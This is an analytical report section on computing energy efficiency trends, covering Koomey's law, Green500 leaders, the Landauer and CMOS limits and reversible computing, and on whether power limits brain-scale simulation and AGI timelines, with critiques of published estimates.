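Splitting the machine among several sites would avoid the limit on a single connection. Epoch AI has described how a company could train one model on 10 gigawatts spread over a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart. A brain simulated in real time would tolerate less delay, and light takes a millisecond to travel through 200 kilometres of fibre, so neighbouring neurons would have to stay in the same building. Brain regions that exchange signals over long nerve fibres could be several hundred kilometres apart, since those signals already take many milliseconds to arrive. This might make a 3-gigawatt machine practical, but a 100-gigawatt one would still need about 80 sites the size of New Carlisle.

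## Projecting efficiency forward, and its physical limits

A 100-gigawatt simulation of neurons' electrical behaviour would fit on a 2.7-gigawatt site if computers became 37 times as efficient. To turn a shortfall like that into a date, a forecaster needs a doubling time, the number of years efficiency takes to double:

**doubling time = years between two measurements ÷ log₂(later figure ÷ earlier figure)**

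The log₂ of a number is how many doublings it takes to reach that number from 1, so log₂ 8 is 3. If efficiency rose from 5 to 40 GFLOPS/W in six years, it increased eightfold, or doubled every two years. At that rate, a further 37-fold improvement, which is 5.2 doublings, would take another 10.4 years.

The arithmetic is easy, but the rate has changed several times, and forecasters who picked the wrong one have missed badly.

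### Koomey's law

In *Implications of Historical Trends in the Electrical Efficiency of Computing* (2011), Jonathan Koomey and three colleagues compiled the speed and power use of computers from the vacuum-tube machines of 1946 to those of 2009. They found that computations per kilowatt-hour had doubled about every 1.57 years, which amounts to 40 doublings, or roughly a trillionfold improvement, over the 63 years. Most of the improvement came from shrinking the components, because smaller switches need less charge and work faster.

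Koomey and Samuel Naffziger of the chip maker AMD later found that the doubling time had lengthened to roughly 2.6 years after 2000. The main cause was the end of Dennard scaling, which had let engineers lower the voltage with each generation. Doubling every 2.6 years multiplies efficiency by 14 in a decade, compared with 83 for doubling every 1.57 years.

Both rates describe computers running at peak load. Subramaniam and colleagues consider this a limitation, because few real machines do. For some years, efficiency in everyday use kept improving faster than peak efficiency, as laptops and servers got better at saving power while idle. A brain-scale computer that runs continuously would gain little from these idle savings.

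### The 2013 Green500 projection

Subramaniam and colleagues wanted to know whether supercomputers would reach an exaflop/s on 20 megawatts, which takes 50 GFLOPS/W. The most efficient machine at the time managed 2.5. They took the eight Green500 lists from June 2009 to November 2012 and averaged the 5, 10, 50 and 100 most efficient machines on each, so that one small machine could not distort the trend. They numbered the lists 1 to 8 and fitted a straight line to each set of averages. For the top five, the line was:

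**GFLOPS/W = 0.287 × list number + 0.035**

For November 2020 (list 24), the line gives 6.93 GFLOPS/W, and 50 GFLOPS/W is 7.2 times higher. An exaflop/s machine with the projected efficiency would have drawn 144 megawatts. The other groups' lines give lower efficiencies. The table gives the R² of each fit, which is the share of the variation that the line accounts for (1 would be a perfect fit).

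| Machines averaged | Gain per list (GFLOPS/W) | R² | Line extended to November 2020 (GFLOPS/W) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 5 | 0.287 | 0.96 | 6.93 |
| Top 10 | 0.279 | 0.93 | 6.60 |
| Top 50 | 0.205 | 0.85 | 4.76 |
| Top 100 | 0.149 | 0.84 | 3.49 |

In November 2020, Nvidia's DGX SuperPOD led the Green500 with 26.2 GFLOPS/W, and the top five systems averaged about 25.1, which was 3.6 times the projection. Frontier entered the list in June 2022 with 1.102 exaflop/s at 21.1 megawatts, or 52.2 GFLOPS/W. The projected trend would have reached only 7.8 GFLOPS/W by then.

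The mistake was fitting a straight line, which adds the same amount every year, in this case 0.57 GFLOPS/W. That was about 25% growth in 2012 but would have been only 8% in 2020, so the model included a slowdown that nothing in the data supported. Chip improvements tend to multiply efficiency, and over three and a half years exponential growth can look straight enough for a linear fit to reach an R² of 0.96.

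The same paper contains a better example of why a high R² doesn't make a projection reliable. Subramaniam and colleagues also fitted lines to the falling energy used per operation. The line for the top 100 machines had the best fit of all, with an R² of 0.98, but extending it by less than a year gives zero joules per operation in the autumn of 2013.

A forecast based on Koomey's law instead would have been about as wrong in the other direction. Starting from 2.5 GFLOPS/W in November 2012 and doubling every 1.57 years gives 85 GFLOPS/W by November 2020, 3.3 times the actual leader's figure. Starting from the 2.14 GFLOPS/W of Titan, the fastest supercomputer in November 2012, the law gives 50 GFLOPS/W around the end of 2019. Frontier reached that level two and a half years later, so the forecast of the date was decent despite the large error in efficiency.

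### The leaders since 2007

These are the leaders of the Green500 each November:

| Year | Leader | Main processor | GFLOPS/W |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | Blue Gene/P, UK | IBM PowerPC | 0.36 |
| 2008 | BladeCenter cluster, Poland | IBM Cell | 0.54 |
| 2009 | QPACE, Germany | IBM Cell | 0.72 |
| 2010 | Blue Gene/Q prototype, US | IBM PowerPC | 1.68 |
| 2011 | Blue Gene/Q, US | IBM PowerPC | 2.03 |
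| 2012 | Beacon, US | Intel Xeon Phi | 2.50 |
| 2013 | TSUBAME-KFC, Japan | Nvidia K20X | 4.50 |
| 2014 | L-CSC, Germany | AMD S9150 | 5.27 |
| 2015 | Shoubu, Japan | PEZY-SC | 7.03 |
| 2016 | DGX SaturnV, US | Nvidia P100 | 9.46 |
| 2017 | Shoubu system B, Japan | PEZY-SC2 | 17.0 |
| 2018 | Shoubu system B, Japan | PEZY-SC2 | 17.6 |
| 2019 | A64FX prototype, Japan | Fujitsu A64FX | 16.9 |
| 2020 | DGX SuperPOD, US | Nvidia A100 | 26.2 |
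| 2021 | MN-3, Japan | MN-Core | 39.4 |
| 2022 | Henri, US | Nvidia H100 | 65.1 |
| 2023 | Henri, US | Nvidia H100 | 65.4 |
| 2024 | JEDI, Germany | Nvidia GH200 | 72.7 |
| 2025 | KAIROS, France | Nvidia GH200 | 73.3 |
| 2026 | KAIROS, France | Nvidia GH200 | 73.3 |

The doubling time depends heavily on which years go into it:

| Period (November to November) | Growth | Doubling time (years) |
|---|---|---|
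| 2007 to 2012 | 7.0-fold | 1.8 |
| 2012 to 2022 | 26-fold | 2.1 |
| 2012 to 2025 | 29-fold | 2.7 |
| 2007 to 2026 | 205-fold | 2.5 |
| 2022 to 2026 | 1.13-fold | 23 |

The long-run doubling time of 2.7 years obscures a sharp slowdown. The energy efficiency of the leading machines doubled every 2.1 years from 2012 to 2022, but has risen 13% since late 2022, or about 3% a year.

The leading efficiency on this list also stalled from 2017 to 2019, even falling slightly, and then nearly quadrupled in three years, so a plateau doesn't prove that progress has ended. But the current plateau is longer and affects several designs at once. In November 2024, TOP500 ranked a French machine with AMD's MI300A third, at 69.1 GFLOPS/W, within 5% of JEDI, which uses Nvidia chips.

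Even the 13% figure may overstate the leaders' progress. Henri, the best small machine of 2023, ran at 2.88 petaflop/s on 44 kilowatts. Dividing speed by power gives 65.5 GFLOPS/W, which matches its listed efficiency to within rounding. KAIROS, the best small machine of 2026, is listed at 73.3 GFLOPS/W, but the same calculation gives 66.3, about 1% more than Henri.

The efficiency of very large machines has improved somewhat faster because it started lower. Frontier had 52.2 GFLOPS/W in 2022 and HPC7 has 65.4 in 2026, an increase of about 6% a year, or a doubling every 12 years. This is the most relevant of these rates for planning a large machine that does FP64 work.

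### Does low precision explain the plateau?

Chip makers now earn most of their money from AI, so they may have stopped improving the 64-bit arithmetic that the Green500 measures. Nvidia's ratings for its flagship chips allow a rough test of this. The table divides each chip's peak speed on matrix arithmetic by its maximum power, leaving out the doubling in speed that Nvidia claims for skipped zeros.

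| Chip | Year | Maximum power (W) | FP64 (GFLOPS/W) | FP16 (GFLOPS/W) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100 | 2017 | 300 | 26 | 420 |
| A100 | 2020 | 400 | 49 | 780 |
| H100 | 2022 | 700 | 96 | 1,410 |
| Blackwell (in the GB200) | 2024 | 1,200 | 38 | 2,080 |
| Rubin | 2026 | 1,800 | 18 | 2,220 |

Up to the H100, FP64 and FP16 efficiency rose at nearly the same pace, doubling every 2.7 to 2.8 years. Then FP64 efficiency fell by four-fifths while FP16 efficiency kept rising. AMD made a similar choice with the MI355X, which has about the same FP64 rating as the MI300X but uses nearly twice the power. This is why a chip announced in 2022 or 2023 still leads the Green500 at the end of 2026.

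Whether the shift to low precision explains the whole plateau depends on how chip progress is measured. FP16 efficiency rose 1.57-fold between the H100 and Rubin. If FP64 efficiency had risen as much, the best machine would now reach about 115 GFLOPS/W. If the trend up to 2025 had continued, efficiency would have risen from Henri's 65 GFLOPS/W to about 180. By this measure, the shift away from FP64 explains roughly half of the shortfall, and slower progress in the underlying technology explains the rest.

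Efficiency has risen faster in FP8 than in FP64. Nvidia rates Rubin at 17.5 × 10^15 FP8 operations per second in training, or about 9,700 GFLOPS/W, 3.4 times the H100's figure. That is a doubling every 2.2 years, and FP64 efficiency would be above 200 GFLOPS/W today if it had kept up. By this measure, low precision accounts for all of the gain. But some of the FP8 gain comes from giving more of the chip to 8-bit circuits at the expense of wider ones. Designers can repeat that change only a limited number of times, because each move to a narrower format leaves fewer bits to remove.

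Actual progress also seems to have slowed, judging by two supercomputers with AMD chips. On the mixed-precision benchmark HPL-MxP, El Capitan reaches 563 GFLOPS/W, while Frontier, whose chips are about two years older, reaches 463. At that rate of 22% in two years, efficiency doubles about every seven years.

Record-low turnover on the TOP500 also leaves the Green500 with fewer new machines to rank. According to *Ефект плато в ексафлопсну еру. Що показав 68-й рейтинг TOP500* (Компьютерное Обозрение, 2026), a Ukrainian trade press article, the combined speed of all 500 machines still grew by 4.4%, and investment is shifting towards specialised AI sites, which rarely run HPL.

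Nvidia could end the plateau by working around the FP64 problem in software, which builds 64-bit matrix arithmetic out of several lower-precision operations. The company says this gives Rubin up to 200 trillion FP64 operations per second, six times the rate of its FP64 circuits. At 1,800 watts, that is 111 GFLOPS/W, slightly above the H100's 96. A Rubin machine that ran HPL this way might lead the Green500 by a modest margin.

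### The trend for AI accelerators

Epoch AI's 2024 analysis of AI hardware, which covers GPUs and custom chips from companies such as Google and Meta, found that the energy efficiency of the leading chips rose about 40% a year, doubling every 2.1 years. That is far faster than the Green500's recent improvement and slightly faster than its trend since 2012.

Since the H100, Nvidia's FP16 figures have improved by about 12% a year, which is below this trend, and its FP8 figures by about 36%, which is close to it. A forecaster who uses the 40% rate should therefore apply it to the format the newest chips favour, and should expect that format to have fewer bits each time. The trend can continue this way only while the computation tolerates lower precision. Carlsmith's guess of 8 bits per synaptic weight leaves room for one more halving, to FP4. Nvidia already promotes FP4 for AI, but its 16 levels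 would be slightly coarser than the 26 distinguishable strengths of a synapse.

None of these trends applies to work that depends mainly on memory. The best energy per operation on the HPCG benchmark fell from about 21,000 picojoules on the K computer in 2011 to 1,870 on Fugaku in 2020, so efficiency doubled every 2.6 years. By 2026 it had fallen only to 1,470, on HPC7, a rate at which efficiency doubles every 17 years.

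### When 20-watt parity would arrive

Matching 10^15 FLOP/s on the brain's own 20 watts takes:

10^15 ÷ 20 = 5 × 10^13 operations per joule, or 50,000 GFLOPS/W

KAIROS reaches 73.28 GFLOPS/W, so parity requires a 680-fold improvement, or 9.4 doublings. That starting point is too pessimistic, since the 10^15 target needs only about 8 bits of precision. A large AI machine that reuses its data heavily is a more suitable starting point. It reaches 1,200 GFLOPS/W, so parity requires a 42-fold improvement, or 5.4 doublings. The table starts from the end of 2026.

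| Trend | Doubling time (years) | Parity, starting from KAIROS | Parity, starting from AI machines at FP8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koomey's law, 1946 to 2009 | 1.57 | 2042 | 2035 |
| Epoch AI, leading AI chips | 2.1 | 2046 | 2038 |
| Koomey's later rate, since 2000 | 2.6 | 2051 | 2041 |
| Green500 leaders, 2012 to 2025 | 2.7 | 2052 | 2041 |
| Green500 leaders, 2022 to 2026 | 23 | about 2250 | about 2150 |

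The dates in the last column, apart from the final row, are less reliable than their six-year spread suggests. They all depend on a program that reuses its weights as heavily as HPL-MxP reuses its data, a machine with no cooling overhead, and a rate of improvement that holds for a decade or more. The 2013 projection was off by a factor of 3.6 after eight years, which is nearly two doublings, or about four years at Epoch AI's rate.

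A more optimistic projection could start from Rubin's peak FP8 rating of 9,700 GFLOPS/W, which needs only a fivefold improvement, and arrive at a date around 2032, but it would ignore the memory, network and idle time of a real machine.

Matching the brain's efficiency would take much longer if the computer has to reproduce the brain's traffic. Delivering 10^14 synaptic events a second on 20 watts allows 0.2 picojoules per event. The CoreWeave cluster used 14,000 picojoules per event on the Graph500 benchmark, 70,000 times that. At the recent rate of improvement on memory-bound work, the 16 efficiency doublings needed to close the gap would take almost three centuries. Neuromorphic chips are much closer, and Intel's Hala Point is rated at 7 picojoules per event.

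For the larger targets, parity is a poor goal. At 10^18 FLOP/s it is 19 doublings away from KAIROS.

Fitting a machine on a large site is far easier than reaching parity with the brain. Efficiency must double 5.2 times for the 100-gigawatt simulation to run on the 2.7 gigawatts planned for Fairwater. That would happen around 2038 at Epoch AI's rate, 2041 at the long-run Green500 rate, and 2150 at the recent Green500 rate. The estimate depends far more on the choice of rate than on anything else. The slowest rate is a real possibility for this simulation because neuron equations may need higher numerical precision than chip makers now prioritize.

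### The Landauer limit

Physics can limit how far efficiency trends continue. In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, argued that erasing information always produces some heat, however well the machine is designed.

The argument uses a memory made of a single gas molecule in a box with a partition across the middle. The memory holds a 0 if the molecule is on the left and a 1 if it is on the right. Erasing the bit means making sure the molecule ends up on the left without first finding out where it is. One way is to remove the partition, so that the molecule can move through the whole volume V, and then slowly push a piston in from the right until the molecule is confined to the left half.

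A single molecule in a volume v exerts a pressure of kT/v, where T is the temperature in kelvins (degrees above absolute zero) and k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin. The work the piston does is the pressure added up over the change in volume:

**W = ∫ (kT/v) dv, from V/2 to V, = kT ln 2**

The molecule's energy depends only on its temperature, which has not changed, so all of this work ends up in the surroundings as heat. A better device could not release less heat, because the memory started in one of two possible states and finished in a single known one, which lowers its entropy (a measure of how many arrangements are possible) by k ln 2. The second law of thermodynamics requires the entropy of the surroundings to rise by at least that much, which at temperature T takes at least kT ln 2 of heat.

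Antoine Bérut and colleagues tested this in 2012 with a tiny glass bead that a laser held in one of two neighbouring traps. As they moved the bead more slowly from an unknown trap to a chosen one, the average heat fell towards kT ln 2 and levelled off there.

At body temperature, 310 kelvins, the limit is:

1.38 × 10^-23 × 310 × 0.693 = 2.97 × 10^-21 joules per bit

Erasing a bit at body temperature takes at least about 3 × 10^-21 joules, so a brain using 20 watts can erase at most about 7 × 10^21 bits a second. Sandberg's higher figure corresponds to a temperature of about -143 °C.

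Cooling a computer does not lower the minimum total energy needed to erase a bit. Erasing a bit at a lower temperature gives off less heat, but a refrigerator must then pump that heat up to room temperature. Even a perfect refrigerator needs enough work to bring the total back to kT ln 2, where T is room temperature.

Current chips and the brain both use far more energy per operation than the Landauer limit for erasing a bit. An H100 uses about 0.35 picojoules for an FP8 operation, which at the limit would erase 120 million bits. At Meier's figure of 10^-14 joules, one synaptic transmission in the brain uses enough energy to erase 3.4 million bits.

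For the 10^15 target, the Landauer limit is irrelevant in practice. If each operation erased 8 bits, the minimum power would be 24 millionths of a watt. For the 10^22 target, the minimum is 30 watts if each operation erases one bit and about 950 watts if it erases 32. That rules out matching the brain's 20 watts with a machine that imitates its electrical behaviour by ordinary digital arithmetic, although any site could easily supply 950 watts.

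### How far conventional chips can go

Real chips will stop well short of the Landauer limit because a switch needs an energy barrier high enough that random thermal motion does not flip it. The chance of a flip is roughly e^(-E/kT), where E is the height of the barrier. At the Landauer limit, E = kT ln 2, the switch would be wrong half the time.

Suppose a machine performs 10^15 operations a second for ten years, and each operation involves 100 switches. That is about 3 × 10^25 switchings, so for errors to be rare, the chance of an accidental flip has to be below about 10^-25 per switching. This requires an energy barrier of about 58 kT, 83 times the Landauer limit. Each operation needs energy for all of its switches, and each switch also has to charge the wire that carries its result. Wires use much of the energy on a modern chip, and they don't shrink as well as transistors do.

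In *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (2023), Anson Ho, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI estimated the maximum efficiency of processors built with CMOS, the standard chip technology. They combined estimates of the minimum energy used by switching, charging wires and leakage, based partly on Landauer's principle and partly on data from existing hardware. Their central estimate of the maximum is 4.7 × 10^15 FP4 operations per joule, about 200 times what the best processors of the time achieved.

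Converting that to other precisions takes an assumption. If the energy of an operation grows with the square of the number of bits, the limits are as follows:

| Precision | Limit (GFLOPS/W) | Speed on 20 watts (FLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|
| FP4 | 4.7 million | 9 × 10^16 |
| FP8 | 1.2 million | 2 × 10^16 |
| FP16 | 290,000 | 6 × 10^15 |
| FP64 | 18,000 | 4 × 10^14 |

The H100 is 15 times faster at FP16 than at FP64, close to the 16 times that the square rule predicts. But it is only twice as fast at FP8 as at FP16, where the rule predicts four times, so the table is a rough guide.

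Conventional chips could reach parity for 10^15 FLOP/s at 8 bits, where their efficiency limit is more than 20 times what is needed, and at 16 bits, where it is 6 times what is needed. They could not reach it at FP64 because the limit is 2.7 times too low. The dates in the parity table that start from KAIROS therefore make sense only if the work moves to fewer bits. No precision in the table allows 10^18 FLOP/s on 20 watts.

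Rubin's FP16 rating is about 130 times below this ceiling, or seven doublings, which would take until about 2041 at Epoch AI's rate. Extrapolating that rate past the early 2040s would mean exceeding a limit that conventional chips probably can't cross.

The limit leaves plenty of room for machines that can draw megawatts. At FP32, which allows about 73,000 GFLOPS/W, the 10^22 target would need 136 megawatts of IT power. Ho and colleagues combined several estimates that differ widely, so the actual limit could easily be several times higher or lower. They also considered only the processor, and a program that fetches most of its numbers from main memory would reach a different limit much sooner.

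### Reversible computing

The Landauer limit applies to erasing bits, so a computer that erased almost none could in principle go below it. Ordinary logic erases bits constantly. An AND gate takes two bits and outputs 1 only if both are 1. If the output is 0, the inputs could have been 00, 01 or 10, and the circuit has lost the information needed to tell which. A reversible gate keeps enough information that its inputs can always be recovered from its output.

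Keeping everything would fill the memory with intermediate results. In 1973 Charles Bennett, also at IBM, showed how to clear them without erasing. The computer runs the program and saves every intermediate result, copies the answer to a separate place, and then runs the program backwards, which returns the intermediate results to their original blank state. In the simplest version the program takes about twice as long and needs much more memory, but only the bits of the answer ever have to be erased.

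Reversible logic saves energy only if the circuits also move charge gradually. An ordinary chip loses ½CV² each time it charges a wire, where C is the wire's capacitance and V the voltage, because it connects the wire to the supply abruptly. If the supply voltage instead rises gradually over a time t, the loss falls to roughly (RC/t) × CV², where R is the resistance in the path, and the circuit can later recover most of the stored energy by lowering the voltage just as gradually. With an RC of 1 picosecond and a ramp of 100 picoseconds, the loss is about 0.01 CV², a fiftieth of the ordinary loss.

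Reversible circuits save energy by running slowly. A circuit that runs ten times slower needs ten times as many chips for the same output, so spending shifts from electricity to hardware. Below some speed, slowing down further no longer saves energy, because transistors leak current the whole time and a slower operation leaks for longer.

Reversible computing is at an early stage. IEEE Spectrum's *Reversible Computing Escapes the Lab in 2025* (2025) describes a start-up, Vaire Computing, whose first prototype was meant to recover energy in an arithmetic circuit. The company planned a 2027 processor for running AI models and hoped eventually for a 4,000-fold gain in efficiency, perhaps in 10 to 15 years. Vaire then reported a net energy saving of less than a factor of two on its first test chip, on simple circuits.

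If the 4,000-fold gain were achieved and applied to today's 1,200 GFLOPS/W, a 20-watt machine could do about 10^17 FP8 operations a second. That is a hundred times the lowest target and a tenth of the 10^18 needed to update every synapse each millisecond.

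## Deciding whether power is the limit that binds

The dates for parity with the brain and for fitting a simulation onto a site are both based on the assumption that power is the binding limit. That assumption is correct only if a builder given unlimited free electricity and the cooling to match, with nothing else changed, would finish the machine sooner.

This test can use better efficiency in place of free power, but new chips rarely improve efficiency alone. Nvidia's Rubin performs 3.4 times as many FP8 operations per joule as the H100, but also 8.8 times as many per second on each chip. A builder who finishes sooner with Rubin may therefore have been short of chips rather than power. A fair comparison would use a chip that matches the old one in speed, memory and price but draws less power.

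### The three reference targets

| Target (FLOP/s) | Facility power | Hardware needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10^15 | 1 kW to 480 MW, depending on the program | One H100 for the arithmetic, or 1,250 to hold 10^14 one-byte weights |
| 10^18, updating every synapse each millisecond | 206 MW | 250,000 processors like LineShine's |
| 10^22, at best | 100 GW | The equivalent of about 100 million H100s |

Nvidia arguably met the lowest target in 2022, since one H100 can perform almost 2 × 10^15 FP8 operations per second. Storing the program is harder, because each chip has 80 gigabytes of memory and 10^14 one-byte synaptic weights would fill 1,250 H100s. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023), an entry in an Open Philanthropy essay contest, lists a launch price of $349,000 for a server with eight H100s, so the hardware would cost about $55 million. These servers would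 draw about 2 megawatts with cooling and could perform some 2,500 times as many operations per second as the target requires. Memory capacity limits this design more than power does, since free electricity would not reduce the number of chips needed.

Power is the binding limit for a university laboratory with half a megawatt, which could not run those servers at full load. It is not the binding limit for the world as a whole. Nobody has a program known to do everything a brain does on that hardware.

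For a builder with access to a large AI site, the limit is the price of memory bandwidth. A machine running at 10^18 FLOP/s would need 250,000 of LineShine's processors for the memory reads alone, 5.5 times as many as LineShine has, however little power each one drew. At about $57 billion per gigawatt, the rate implied by OpenAI's Stargate programme, a 206-megawatt machine would cost about $12 billion. Its electricity would cost about $270 million a year at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour.

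Power does become the limit under a more pessimistic estimate for the same target. At the efficiency LineShine reached in its whole-brain simulation, 10^18 FLOP/s would take 1.7 gigawatts, more than any site can supply until about 2028. The builder would also need roughly $97 billion and a reason to spend that much on a simulation.

The 10^22 target exceeds every limit. It would need 100 gigawatts, 37 times Fairwater's planned power. Its chips would need nearly three times the power capacity of all the world's AI data centres at the end of 2025, and at Stargate's prices they would cost $5.7 trillion. An unlimited supply of either electricity or chips would still leave the builder short of the other.

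### Electricity against the price of chips

The share of a machine's cost that goes to electricity shows how much a builder would gain from cheaper power. The table gives three estimates. The first assumes an eight-H100 server running at its maximum of 11.3 kilowatts for five years, with a PUE of 1.2 and electricity at 7 to 15 cents per kilowatt-hour. The second uses rental figures from Allyn-Feuer and Sanders. The third uses measurements from *Joules-to-GDP*, in which Zeinali, Saad-Falcon and colleagues (2026) measured the energy AI models used on 220 professional tasks. The strongest model they tested, GLM 5.2, used 0.43 megajoules (0.12 kilowatt-hours) per task, priced here at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour with the same PUE.

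| Basis | Electricity | Total cost | Electricity's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server with eight H100s, owned for five years | $42,000 to $89,000 | $391,000 to $438,000 | 11% to 20% |
| One H100, rented at scale | $0.10 an hour | $2.50 an hour | 4% |
| One professional task by GLM 5.2 | $0.02 | $1.92 | 1% |

Power's share of the cost is smaller in the lower rows of the table because a rental price also covers the owner's profit, the building and idle time, and because a processor draws less than its maximum power while it waits. The first row leaves out the building, so 20% is probably too high. Halving the server's power would save 5% to 10% of its total cost, while halving its purchase price would save 40% to 45%.

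Electricity could come to cost more than the server. If chips became 100 times cheaper but drew as much power as before, the server would cost about $3,500 and its electricity at least $42,000. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders therefore consider energy the harder problem in the long run. Factories can make chips cheaper by familiar means, such as producing more of them, but transistor physics limits how far the energy used per operation can fall.

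### Krauss's 120 years

Krauss (2015), in *What, Me Worry?*, a short essay for the website Edge, used energy to explain why thinking computers were not close. The argument takes one paragraph:

- A computer with the storage and processing capability of the human mind would need more than 10 terawatts.
- The brain uses about 10 watts, so the computer is worse by a factor of 10^12.
- Operations per watt had been doubling about every three years over the previous decade.
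- A factor of 10^12 is about 40 doublings, which would take 120 years.
- Each doubling needs a fairly radical change in technology, so 40 of them are extremely unlikely unless computers start to work in an essentially different way.

Krauss's arithmetic is correct, though using 20 watts for the brain would remove one doubling, or three years. In a 2016 reply, Sandberg objects that efficiency doubled every 1.57 years according to Koomey's law, which would shorten the wait to 63 years. Koomey later estimated that efficiency had doubled about every 2.6 years since 2000, which gives a wait of 104 years, so Krauss was closer to the truth.

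The 10 terawatts is much weaker. Sandberg's reconstruction, 4 × 10^20 operations per second, assumes 25 nanojoules per operation, an average for all the world's computers. But that average included many old and inefficient processors, and nobody would build a thinking machine out of those. Sandberg notes that the Titan X, an Nvidia graphics card on sale at the time, used 0.04 nanojoules per operation. At that efficiency, 4 × 10^20 operations per second would have taken 16 gigawatts, about 600 times less than Krauss's figure. KAIROS would need less again:

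4 × 10^20 operations per second ÷ 7.328 × 10^10 operations per joule = 5.5 × 10^9 watts, or 5.5 gigawatts

Cooling brings that to about 6.6 gigawatts, 2.4 times what Fairwater is due to have. An AI machine reaching 1,200 GFLOPS/W at FP8 would need a third of a gigawatt, which New Carlisle can already supply. These figures all assume a program that reuses its data heavily. Krauss's figure of 10 terawatts suits a machine that copies neurons in as much detail as the mouse-cortex simulation, but Krauss does not argue in the essay that a thinking computer needs that much detail.

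The 120 years is the wait until a computer matches the brain's 20 watts, but a machine can be useful long before then. If Krauss was right about both the 10 terawatts and the three-year doubling time, bringing the machine down to Fairwater's 2.7 gigawatts would take 12 doublings of efficiency, or about 36 years from 2015. Starting from the Titan X's 16 gigawatts, it would take fewer than three doublings, or about eight years.

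Sandberg also questions what follows from an energy estimate, even a good one. He says that few AI developers think computers must keep their current architecture, though Krauss also expected it to change, so they hardly disagree on this. He adds that worrying about superintelligence does not require expecting it soon, since making it safe could take a long time, and that consciousness is probably irrelevant to whether a machine can pursue goals competently.

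There was also evidence that 10 terawatts was too high. A graphics processor drawing about a hundred watts could already transcribe speech fairly well. If matching a brain took 10 terawatts, that processor would match only a hundred-billionth of a brain, and understanding speech surely takes up more of the brain than that.

Sandberg's main point is that a machine need not use as much energy as a person for the same mental task. A simplified neuron model can need a hundredth of the computation of a detailed one, and special-purpose chips can cut energy use by another factor of 10 to 100. Whether the machine simulates neurons or does the task directly matters more. Sorting a list of a thousand items takes a person about an hour, during which a 20-watt brain uses 72,000 joules. A 100-watt processor that sorts it in ten microseconds uses a thousandth of a joule. The person is slow because each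 deliberate step of the sorting involves huge numbers of neurons.

Sandberg also estimated the least energy brain-like activity might need, using a simple neuron model in which each spike destroys about one bit of information about the network's past. At 10^11 spikes per second, the Landauer limit works out to less than a billionth of a watt. Sandberg calls this a very weak bound, since it doesn't show whether anyone could build a machine that came near it.

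Sandberg argues that the brain proves only that a system as efficient as the brain can exist, and that other systems could do the same tasks with far less energy or far more. The brain's efficiency therefore doesn't establish how much energy AI would need, so it can't support a confident forecast that AI is distant. Sandberg concludes that anyone who wants reassurance on that point needs a tighter constraint than an energy estimate.

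### Multiplying a brain by eight billion

In *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence*, Stiefel and Coggan avoid Krauss's main weakness by starting from a measured simulation, the Blue Brain Project's model of 10 million neurons. It drew about 270 kilowatts and ran about 30,000 times slower than real time. Scaling the power up to 100 billion neurons gives 2.7 gigawatts. At the same speed, a machine of that size would need a year to simulate about 17 minutes of brain activity.

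They then put four factors into a formula:

**power of a superintelligence = brain's power × computers' relative inefficiency × number of people × superiority**

The estimate multiplies the brain's 12 watts by three factors. The first is the computer's inefficiency relative to the brain, 2.7 × 10^13. The second is the number of people, 8 billion, because a superintelligence would have to outdo humanity's combined intellect. The third is the degree of superiority, set at 3 because a chimpanzee's brain is about a third the size of a human's. The total is 7.8 × 10^24 watts, about a fiftieth of the Sun's output. Surpassing a single person would take 9.7 × 10^14 watts, some 800 times the generating capacity of the United States.

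Dividing 2.7 gigawatts by 12 watts gives 2.25 × 10^8, not the paper's 9 × 10^8, so the paper's inefficiency figure is four times too high. With this corrected, a real-time copy of one brain needs about 80 terawatts. The gap is so large that a factor of four hardly matters, and the assumptions matter much more.

The estimated inefficiency depends on which simulation is used. Blue Brain's run used about 780 joules to simulate one neuron for one second. The 2025 mouse cortex simulation on Fugaku used about 96, which would lower the 80-terawatt estimate to about 10. The two models differ in detail, so not all of that eightfold drop is progress, but such estimates can quickly go out of date.

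The factor of 8 billion is the hardest to defend. Stiefel and Coggan say that ten people working together do not produce ten times the thinking of one, yet their formula multiplies by the number of people. A brain-scale computer has to match one person, so neither this factor nor the factor of three applies to it.

Their argument rests on the premise that a machine as intelligent as a person must do as much computation as the brain. They accept that it could omit some biological detail, but they consider the possible saving, a factor of 1,000, far too small. With that saving, simulating one brain at the newer simulation's energy per neuron would take about 10 gigawatts. This is nearly four times Fairwater's power, so power would still be the limit that binds, but it is about 1% of US generating capacity. Their conclusion that civilisation could not supply the energy depends on matching billions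 of brains or copying one in full detail.

Stiefel and Coggan also moderated their claim. Their earlier version, *A Hard Energy Use Limit of Artificial Superintelligence*, describes a "hard limit", but the published paper confines the argument to current computer architectures and suggests imitating biology as a way around the limit. Takahashi (2023) reaches a milder version of the same view in *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence*, a translation of a 2018 paper. Takahashi calculates that physical law allows an ordinary device to have the brain's computing power, but expects performance far beyond a human's to take a great deal of energy on conventional computers. Thermodynamic efficiency is one of six constraints Takahashi lists. Another is whether anyone can design a machine that acts with human-like versatility at a realistic cost.

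### Power as one step among ten

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders treat power the same way, but with probabilities. Their subject is "transformative AGI", meaning AI that does nearly all human work for less than $25 an hour by 2043. They break it into ten steps and estimate the chance of each, assuming the earlier ones have happened:

| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| Someone invents the algorithms | 60% |
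| The systems learn faster than people do | 40% |
| Running one costs less than $25 an hour | 16% |
| Cheap, capable robots exist | 60% |
| Production of chips and power grows enormously | 46% |
| Regulation does not derail progress | 70% |
| AI itself does not cause a delay | 90% |
| War does not derail progress | 70% |
| Pandemics do not derail progress | 90% |
| A severe depression does not derail progress | 95% |
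| **All ten** | **0.4%** |

Setting both hardware steps, running cost and production, to 100% raises the product of the paper's ten probabilities only to about 5%. Transformative AGI would still be unlikely on these estimates even if hardware and electricity were free and unlimited, so power can't be the only limit in the argument. The paper acknowledges that multiplying ten probabilities almost always gives a small result. Raising several of the estimates at once would make the result much larger.

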